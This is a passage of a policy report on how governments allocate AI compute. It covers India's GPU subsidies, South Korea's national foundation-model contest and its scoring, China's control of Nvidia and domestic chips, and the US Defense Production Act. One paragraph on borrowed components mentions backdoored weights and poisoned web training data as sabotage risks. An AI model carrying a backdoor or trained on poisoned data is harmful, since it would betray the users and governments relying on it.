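Slow uptake then became the bigger problem. The 15,114 GPUs in use in February were 38% of the roughly 40,000 on the portal, which had just over 300 users after almost a year. Takshashila suggests that bureaucratic hurdles may be keeping people out. A start-up, for example, needs official recognition and a record of work in AI. In Canada, by contrast, researchers requested more than twice the available GPU time. At a quarter of the market price, demand in India should exceed supply, so either approval is too hard to get or few Indian organisations have work ready for so many GPUs.

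The Indian government nevertheless plans to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia B200s, which succeed the H100 generation. It would be cheaper to first make small awards nearly automatic, as EuroHPC does with its 5,000-hour Playground grants. IndiaAI at least sets each recipient a deadline to start using its GPUs, which discourages companies from holding an award in reserve.

Sahdev's more basic objection is that the mission subsidises the wrong input, because compute gets cheaper every year without public help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. He is right about the long run, and a language model for speakers of a neglected language does need that data. But H100 rental prices jumped a month after he wrote in August 2026, and a start-up that needs to train a model this year can't wait for them to fall again.

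The models from subsidised companies that Vaishnaw described to parliament in July include two Sarvam models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani and BharatGen's multilingual models, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, 2026). Its largest model has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Size is a poor measure of quality, and a smaller model may serve Indian users better and more cheaply, but these are not frontier systems.

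### South Korea's knockout contest

South Korea set a much higher target. Its science ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to build models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

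| Stage | Teams | GPUs for each supported team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s | Naver Cloud and NC AI out, January 2026 |
| Second | 4, with Motif added | 768 B200s | Motif out, August 2026 |
| Third | 3 | About 1,000 B200s | Two finalists to be chosen |
| Final, during 2027 | 2 | 1,000 GPUs | |

The first-stage figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no GPUs at that stage because the government was renting chips from them for the project. SK Telecom had its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. Renting from the two companies made good use of existing hardware, but it also let two contestants earn money from the compute supplied for the contest.

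In the first-stage offer, one B200 counts as two H100s. On that basis, 1,000 B200s could repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run about six times in a year, but they are only about 0.1% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

The date of the last elimination is uncertain. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported in October that the ministry would choose the finalists by the end of 2026, but 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, puts the evaluation in February 2027.

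### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry had planned to drop one team in January but dropped two. NC AI's overall score was too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, failed because the ministry judged its model not independent enough, according to Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round*. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Naver complained the evaluators had not considered its explanation. Teams had ten days to object.

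According to The Investor, the project aims to develop models trained from scratch. In the narrow sense, this means that the developer starts with random weights and sets all of them through its own training. A model that copies a published design can still qualify. A model is harder to classify if its language component is new but it uses somebody else's ready-made component for another task, such as interpreting images.

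How much borrowing to allow depends on why the country wants its own model. If it fears a sudden withdrawal like that of Anthropic's Fable in June, a downloaded component does no harm, because nobody can take it back. If it fears sabotage, the risk lies in borrowed weights, which may contain a backdoor. Training from scratch gives only partial protection, because text from the web may include poisoned documents like those in the Isambard-AI study. If the purpose is to develop skilled engineers, a borrowed part matters only if they were meant to learn by building it.

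A strict rule against borrowed components is easier to defend when companies compete for public GPUs, because it stops a team from winning with another company's work. But it may also reward a worse model. The best policy for users would be to allow borrowed components, require teams to declare them, and deduct points according to how hard each one would be to replace.

The ministry held an unplanned second-chance round to fill the vacant place. Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI all said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The GPUs were not worth the damage a second defeat would have done to their reputations. Motif Technologies, a little-known start-up, won the place and received 768 B200s.

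### How the best benchmark score lost

In the second evaluation, benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, an expert panel for 35, specialist users for 15 and members of the public for 10. The ministry at first announced only the names of the teams that passed. It published every score after Motif asked for the full results and the other teams agreed (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

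| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total | Total without users (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 51.8 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 51.7 |

Motif came first on benchmarks but last overall. The user evaluation appears to have determined the outcome, since on benchmark and expert scores alone (last column), Motif would have been second and LG would have been eliminated. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, however, said that the user evaluation had not determined the outcome, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

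The users were 49 specialists and 185 members of the public, and they knew which company had made each model. *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026) reports the criticism that people may have favoured names they recognised. LG and SK Telecom are household names in South Korea. The ministry had considered hiding the names but thought it pointless, since users can often find out which model they are using by asking it the right questions. It also said that it had settled the criteria after several discussions with the teams, and that none had objected to the final version.

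That reply addresses a complaint about changing the rules midway, but not one about bias. Agreement from the better-known teams proves little, and the newcomer would have risked its place by objecting. Hiding names can still reduce bias. A determined user can identify a model, but many of the 185 members of the public would probably not have tried. The ministry was right to include users, because a model that tops the benchmarks but frustrates its users is of little value to the country.

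The ministry now seems to accept some of this. In November, the agency that runs the tests sought to rent GPUs for a blind evaluation, though the ministry has not confirmed that it will use one. The contract bars any cloud service that belongs to a contestant or its affiliates. It also requires the test questions and model weights to stay on a private network without internet access.

Experts have also disagreed about the benchmarks. 서 (2026) collected their advice in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an outside index only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the score, so that the national budget isn't spent optimising for a foreign leaderboard. He would also replace users' impressions with reproducible measures, such as response time and the cost of running the model. An Kwang-seop of Sejong University warned that reusing old tests encourages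 teams to train for them. Contests usually have this weakness, and the best remedy is to change the tests between stages while making sure teams still know what general abilities the government wants.

### From a contest to a single project

South Korea's models are good but well short of the target. Motif's model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best result of any Korean model, while the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, scored 61 (Money Today, 2026). Motif's score is 77% of the leader's, and meeting the 95% target would have required 58. Percentages of an index are a crude measure, since the last few points may be the hardest to gain. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's entry, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, which is more than six times as many as Sarvam's largest model has.

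The government has concluded that a contest will not close the gap with frontier models. In an October interview (안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*), Ryu said that 1,000 GPUs for each company were too few to catch up, and that companies and experts had agreed resources should be concentrated. The contest will continue but focus more on models for particular industries. The government will also invest in a separate frontier project with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Nam puts the government's investment at 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 800 billion won for training data, and companies must match it. On 2 December, parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for the project.

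Ryu said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and set a goal of coming close to the best Chinese open models.

A contest had advantages in 2025, when the government had few GPUs and did not know which companies could use them well. Through it the government discovered Motif, which a committee choosing one national champion would probably have overlooked. But every team had to train its own model, so the country funded similar work several times. Ryu admitted that elimination had also "created a stigma" for the losing teams, and called this an unavoidable result of scarce resources. Reducing those teams' GPUs instead of removing them all would have been kinder, but would have left fewer for the winners.

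### Charges of favouritism

A company gains more from being chosen when the block of GPUs is larger. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha argued that the frontier project could give a privileged group control of a company with 16 trillion won in capital. He said 5 trillion would come from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, who might feel pressured to contribute. He also objected that the ministry had not handed over the documents behind the decision.

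The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that he had changed the plan to prevent favouritism. He had first thought of giving the project to the contest's two finalists, but each would have received more than 10,000 GPUs instead of about 1,000. The ministry will now hold an open call, and the state will buy shares rather than make a grant, so that the public gets some of any profit (서 (2026), *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). He was less convincing about the documents. Some of the meetings had no minutes, and the finance authorities opposed releasing the first draft of the budget, though lawmakers could read it in person.

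An open call is an improvement, and the Korea Development Bank will examine the investment. But the finalists may still get an incentive or priority, because the ministry feels it owes them something for entering the contest. It has not said how large that advantage would be. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wants the government to publish its rules for distributing GPUs early and to set aside a quantity for small companies and university laboratories, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Publishing the rules before anyone applies would address Park's concern better than any assurance from the minister.

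In India, Sarvam announced a service in November 2026 that runs other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and critics asked whether public money had paid for it. The government denied any misuse. It said its support was for developing Indian models and Sarvam's commercial services were separate, as Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports. Sarvam said the service runs on GPUs bought with private investment.

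This may well be true, but a company that gets free GPUs for training can still rent out more of its own. Any recipient of chips at a quarter of the market price has a similar temptation, whether it resells the time openly or sells a service that runs on it. The government could settle the matter by checking the suppliers' logs of what ran on the subsidised machines. South Korea is stricter in a separate scheme that lends government GPUs to research projects and companies. According to DigitalToday, officials check usage every month and take back GPUs that recipients leave idle or use for something else.

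Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that recipients should be accountable for public support but blame the policy more than the company. They argue that India has backed selected champions without developing the rest of an AI industry. Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models partly supports this view, since it would have less reason to do so if it had enough paying customers for its own. South Korea has the same difficulty. Bae has acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models.

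Taking shares in the companies that receive GPUs is a sensible answer to the complaint that the public pays and companies profit. Judging by the Ada Lovelace Institute's findings, both countries are ahead of most governments on this. But owning part of a developer makes safety oversight harder, because the government loses money if it delays a release. After a 4.7 trillion won investment, a minister would find it very hard to announce that the national model was too dangerous to publish.

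### Open release and safety tests

South Korea encouraged teams to publish their models from the start. The selectors in 2025 gave high scores for open-source plans, and LG planned to release its K-EXAONE model openly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. The case for openness is strong when taxpayers have paid for a model, because smaller companies can build on it and researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. But neither the ministry nor the developer could withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous.

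The added danger is probably small today, because anyone who wants a capable model without safeguards can already download a Chinese one that is better than South Korea's. Ryu's goal for a project ten times larger is to come close to the best Chinese open models. The danger would grow if the frontier project succeeded, or if China stopped releasing its models and South Korea's became the best available.

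The time to prepare is before then. The ministry's breakdown of the second evaluation has no separate score for safety, although the experts could have considered it within their 35 points. A separate safety test with a pass mark would be better than adding points for safety, because a dangerous model could make up the lost points by being popular.

South Korea has nearly everything it needs for such a test. The November contract calls for twelve days' use of machines with enough memory to hold a model of up to a trillion parameters. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips would provide that memory, and running them for twelve days comes to about 4,600 GPU-hours, worth perhaps $15,000–20,000. Testers could use the same isolated machines to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before its developer publishes it. They would need more time and some specialists, but the compute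 would cost a tiny fraction of what training does.

India could attach the same condition to its full subsidy. It might pay for 90% of a training run in advance and withhold the rest until the developer passed an independent test. On the example award of $5.9 million, the developer would have about $590,000 at stake, which is enough for a start-up to take the test seriously. The condition would matter less to Sarvam, which was raising $300 million from private investors.

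## China: state direction of scarce chips

India and South Korea use public money to get GPUs to companies that would struggle to pay for them. China's largest technology companies have the money but can't buy all the chips they want. The United States limits what Nvidia may sell them, Chinese factories can't make enough substitutes, and the Chinese government restricts imports to protect those factories. Tencent, which owns WeChat, could not get enough GPUs in 2025, so it invested less than it had planned, 79.2 billion yuan (about $12 billion), according to China Securities Journal (2026).

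Chinese authorities steer compute in four ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Instrument | Who decides | On the record | From unnamed sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Nvidia purchases | Central officials, including the industry ministry | Limits exist, and few chips had arrived by July | Procedure, quantities, companies approved |
| Direction of domestic chips | Central authorities | Huawei can't meet demand | Priority for Huawei, ban on foreign chips in state-backed data centres |
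| Compute vouchers | Provinces and cities | Rules and budgets | Little |
| National computing network | Central planners, with provinces and cities | Targets, capacity, standards | Little |

### Which Nvidia chips may enter

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. By the end of May 2026, US officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The obstacle was now partly in Beijing, where officials feared that large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry and also cited cybersecurity.

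Chinese officials began to relent in July because developers were short of compute. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

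By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, these 20,000 chips equal about 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A few other companies expected similar shipments. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland. They could ship chips to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the power to run them.

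These quantities come from unnamed people. The evidence that the restriction is real is firmer. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In September, an Nvidia spokesperson blamed both American controls and "China's own limits on US imports" (ChinaTechNews, *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips*, 2026).

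That comment was about the RTX PRO 5500, a chip for desktop computers that complies with US export rules. Two people told Liu that the industry ministry had asked companies for their purchase plans and had told some that it intended to approve them (*China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, of which Nvidia might deliver 5–10%, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts deliveries by early 2027 at only tens of thousands.

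Total Chinese orders had passed 10 million by December, although Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years (정 (2026), *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*). Some buyers probably ordered more than they need, which Canada's practice of scaling down requests also encourages. The ministry faces the same problem when it asks companies how many chips they need, but unlike Canada, it has not published a way to check their answers.

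Beijing's preference for keeping Nvidia hardware abroad also depended on Chinese companies being able to use it there. On 16 November the United States began requiring licences for AI chips bound for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to people quoted in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

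### Who gets the domestic chips

Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI chips for Huawei but has limited capacity for advanced designs. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had begun to intervene in how SMIC allocated its output and were trying to give Huawei priority. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) adds that Beijing had reportedly ordered all state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

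If the reports are right, SMIC's customers face something close to an unpublished priority order. A company that waits longer for its chips can't tell whether Huawei displaced it or the factory was full, so it has nothing to appeal.

Estimates of output vary widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month. Huawei's Ascend AI chips needed at most 20,000 of these, and SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. But AsiaOne's sources say domestic production still can't keep pace with demand, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was limiting foreign sales because it could not supply China. Both accounts could be true if factories make enough chips but lack the memory to go with them, or if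 too many of the chips are faulty. An industry executive quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said the problem was still "the quality and quantity of the output".

One argument for favouring Huawei is that a country with few chips can train larger models if it makes many of one kind, and its programmers need to learn only one system. But Huawei also sells cloud services and develops models, so its competitors would depend on it for chips. Many are trying to avoid this. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs, and Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. These chips also have to be manufactured, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers under the new US rules. Giving Huawei priority at SMIC therefore hurts the other companies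 more than it did a year ago.

### How a voucher works

Smaller companies rent their compute, and local governments pay part of the bill through vouchers. Shanghai sets aside 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). That is roughly what India had allocated nationally by May. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers that pay for using AI models (廉, 2026).

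Shanghai's rules for compute vouchers are in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The vouchers cover GPU time for developing or applying large models and AI agents, but not storage, networking or security. The supplier must be unrelated to the applicant, so a group of companies can't collect the subsidy by billing itself.

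Suppose a robotics start-up in Shanghai rents 200,000 GPU-hours at 20 yuan an hour, close to November's price for an H100, and spends another 400,000 yuan on storage and networking. Suppose also that the city pays 30% of eligible costs.

| | Bill (yuan) | City pays | Start-up pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 4,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Storage and networking | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
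| Total | 4,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 3,200,000 |

The start-up saves 27% of its total bill. If Shanghai spent its entire budget on vouchers like this one, it could issue about 830 a year and support 167 million GPU-hours, 3.5 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Because the start-up still pays most of the cost, it has little reason to rent hours it doesn't need. But a company that can't pay the remaining 3.2 million yuan gets nothing.

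The start-up can apply to the city directly, or its supplier can apply through the city's platform for dispatching compute. The southern province of Jiangxi has its own scheme, and its rules for handling claims took effect in August (Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026)). The province's development and reform commission and its industry department approve claims, while the finance department controls the budget. Officials publish the results and investigate objections before paying. They can reclaim money from applicants who falsify or duplicate claims, and restrict them from applying again. This process is more accountable than what is known of the import approvals, but its supervision rules cover fraud and value for money and do not mention dangerous models.

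Some compute subsidies are large enough to matter. In July Shanghai offered up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent compute for industrial AI, according to Yicai Global (2026). At 20 yuan an hour, 40 million yuan would pay for 2 million GPU-hours, about 70% of what DeepSeek used for V3's main training run.

### The national network and its idle machines

Vouchers also bring customers to data centres that have too few. China built many of these centres in its northern and western regions, where power is cheap, but most demand is in the east. The planned national network would let eastern companies use them. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. Inner Mongolia offers wind and solar power at about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and data takes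 at most 5 milliseconds to travel between the region and Beijing. A national platform is gradually connecting the systems of 31 provinces and regions, and more than 10,000 businesses use its marketplace.

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, and the government wants 9,800 by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The June total equals about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if officials count 8-bit operations, or 2.2 million if they count 16-bit ones. OpenAI's fleet alone was between those two figures at the end of 2025.

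Those figures cover installed capacity, not use, and the government's announcements give no national rate of use. Officials treat underuse as a problem. Zhong Zhihong, the industry ministry's chief engineer, listed better utilisation among the next steps, and He Baohong of CAICT, a state research institute, said the focus of policy had shifted from building centres to whether businesses can find and use them. Putting another tenth of installed capacity to work would add 110,000–220,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the entire reported allowance of H200s.

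China can have idle chips and a severe shortage at once because chips are not interchangeable. A developer training a large model needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, and can't assemble them from small centres in different provinces. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) attributes the mismatch to incompatible hardware, slow connections and poor matching of supply with demand. If state-backed centres really must buy domestic chips, the order guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers but may also fill the centres with hardware that customers find hard to program.

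The government's remedy is a national action plan for linking public compute (*算力互联互通行动计划*), which calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026 and for most public compute to be linked by 2028. The plan describes this work as "market-led", with the government promoting it, so the network is closer to a shared marketplace than to a central office that assigns every GPU. Annual rents for dedicated lines have fallen from over a million yuan to 200,000–300,000, according to China Securities Journal. But Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the newspaper that matching each job to suitable chips near its data remains a very complex problem. The network will probably help small companies that run trained models long before it helps anyone train a frontier model.

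### What the state can see

The same system gives Chinese officials an unusually broad view of compute. Companies that want H200s must reportedly say what they will use them for, and the industry ministry announced in September that it now monitors computing power nationwide. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau requires suppliers that join the city's platform to report the type and scale of their compute. A separate notice on the city's industry nodes assigns each linked resource a unique code and applies common trading rules. An agency with these records could look for unusually large training runs and ask to test the models.

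But officials can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used to train, and none of these measures requires a safety test. Some laboratories have also smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, and smugglers have every reason to stay off a government platform. By keeping most licensed H200s out of the mainland, Beijing also encouraged its most capable developers to train abroad, where it could see less. The new US limits on foreign data centres may bring that work back to China. Chinese officials would then see more of it, while foreign cloud companies, and the governments that can question them, would see less.

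The Chinese authorities that could stop a dangerous training run also have a conflict of interest, because they are trying to prove that China can succeed without American chips. South Korea's government has a similar conflict as a shareholder, but its parliament can at least demand the documents.

### Did scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some people argue that the chip shortage has helped Chinese developers by forcing them to use compute more efficiently. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 with relatively few GPU-hours. China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Huawei chips and raised its training speed by 15–30% by adapting the design to those chips, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). The start-up MiniMax redesigned everything from model structure to hardware to save compute.

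MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called the chip shortage the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, which he scored at 50 out of 100. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 for lack of chips. After the November rules, Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship, and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the US rule "sets everyone back in China."

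These people have an interest in complaining about the controls, but the delays are hard to explain if scarcity is an advantage. A 30% efficiency gain also doesn't make up for losing half a fleet, since it only lets 10,000 chips do the work of 13,000. Better-supplied competitors can copy an efficient method once its developer publishes it and apply it to far more chips. Scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers towards efficiency, but it probably still left them with weaker models than they would otherwise have built.

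### The effect on open-weight models

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a chip shortage in China affects users everywhere. When developers can do fewer training runs, they release fewer models or release them later. This slows proliferation somewhat, but it also delays models that outside safety researchers could study and governments could keep as a fallback.

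Some Chinese companies can still train large models despite the chip shortage. Meituan, a food-delivery company, finished training LongCat 2.0 in June on 50,000 domestic chips. Scarcity may also encourage developers to publish their weights, because users can then run the models on their own hardware instead of the developer's GPUs. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. A ban on releasing the strongest weights would limit proliferation far more than a chip shortage would.

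### Justification at home and abroad

At home the government presents compute as a public utility. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) calls it "indispensable new digital infrastructure", and planners now list the computing network with the water and power networks. An industry ministry campaign that began in April aims to build a system of affordable compute for small and medium-sized companies by the end of 2028 (Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026)). Treating compute as a utility is a good justification for vouchers, which have published rules and go to companies that large buyers might otherwise outbid, but a weak justification for the import approvals, which have reportedly gone to some of the country's richest companies under criteria that nobody outside the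 process can check.

Chinese diplomats present China as the injured party. When the H200 approvals became known, an embassy spokesperson said that China opposed "the politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. The complaint has some force, since American controls have disrupted companies that had been renting compute lawfully. It would be more persuasive if Beijing acknowledged that it also keeps licensed chips from its own developers, and published its reasons.

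## Priority orders: US wartime materials control and the Defense Production Act

Chinese officials have reportedly pushed SMIC to serve Huawei before its other customers. In the United States, the president can openly give that kind of instruction under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. The law grew out of Second World War controls, under which officials rated so many orders top priority that the ratings stopped working.

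### Too many top ratings

In 1942 the US War Production Board rationed steel, copper and aluminium mainly by priority ratings. The Army or Navy put a rating on each order, contractors passed it on to their suppliers, and a mill filled the highest-rated orders first. But nothing effectively limited how many orders could carry the top rating. Top-rated orders soon exceeded what the mills could make, and the same thing happened when officials created higher ratings.

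In this invented example, mills can supply 120,000 tons of steel in a quarter. The Army wants 80,000 tons, and the Navy and the railways want 40,000 each. Half of each customer's orders are urgent. Mills fill top-rated orders first and spread any shortage evenly among orders with the same rating. The table is in thousands of tons.

| | Army | Navy | Railways | Urgent orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
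| Everyone rates honestly | 60 | 30 | 30 | 80 of 80 |
| Army gives all its orders the top rating | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 of 80 |
| Everyone does the same | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 of 80 |
| Board allots fixed tonnages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 80 of 80 |

The Army gains 20,000 tons from the Navy and the railways by calling all its orders urgent, so they have to do the same. Everyone ends up with the tonnage they had at the start, but the mills can no longer tell which orders are urgent, and a quarter of the urgent steel never arrives. Fixed tonnages avoid this because the Army can give each ton to only one contractor, whereas it can give any number of orders a top rating. With 60,000 tons to allocate, it will supply its urgent work first.

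The Board's new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, worked in four steps:

1. Each agency stated how much of each metal its programmes would need.
2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and cut the claims to fit.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of theirs to subcontractors.
4. Mills filled orders that came with an allotment.

The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Quarterly allotments went to fourteen agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, the office that supplied America's allies and the Office of Civilian Supply.

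Agencies could still exaggerate their needs, as applicants to Canada's GPU competition can, but questioning a few large claims was much easier for the Board than checking thousands of ratings.

Historians generally credit the plan with bringing order to the supply of metals, but they disagree about how much it added to output. The plan took full effect almost nineteen months after Pearl Harbor, when most of the wartime rise in arms production had already happened.

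The plan didn't replace ratings entirely. *General Priorities Program*, part of the official history of the atomic bomb project, describes how the project used metal allotments alongside ratings and "directives", which overrode a manufacturer's other instructions. Even after allotting the metals, the government needed a way to rush exceptional orders.

In the Korean War, the government again began with priority ratings and then switched to allotting quantities of materials. Time magazine reported that officials would revive the plan on 1 July to end a "tangle of stopgap priorities". This time civilian producers got no allotments and had to compete for whatever was left.

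### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 with seven sets of powers. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. The government can therefore use the Act to buy chips ahead of other customers, but not to seize them.

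Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services, and to put them ahead of other orders, when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship to civilian buyers.

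A priority order carries one of two ratings, DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated orders. Suppliers must also pass the rating on to their own suppliers, and may not charge more than they would for a comparable unrated order. The Defense Department's two most senior officials decide which programmes get the DX rating, which helps to prevent a repeat of 1942, when too many orders had high priority ratings.

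Suppose a government laboratory urgently needs 1,000 H100s for 30 days to test a new model. It could place a DO order with a cloud company for 720,000 GPU-hours, since Title I covers services as well as goods. The company would have to delay other customers if it had no spare chips. The laboratory would still owe about $2.1 million at November's rent, so a priority order helps a tester that can't get chips in time only if it has the money to pay for them.

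### Is the Act in force?

The DPA has always needed Congress to renew it to stay in force, and its latest expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In early September the president signed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House. The Senate's August text for that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends the DPA to the same date. The Act should therefore still be in force on 5 December, six days before it expires.

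Another lapse is quite possible. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but let it lapse in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies can't award new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during a lapse, but they can arguably place new rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. A safety programme that depended on the DPA would need to place its contracts before the Act expired.

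### Uses and reported threats in AI

In January 2024, the Biden administration used the DPA to make AI developers report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement came from the same executive order that launched the NAIRR pilot. It relied on the Act's power to collect information and did not reallocate any chips. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

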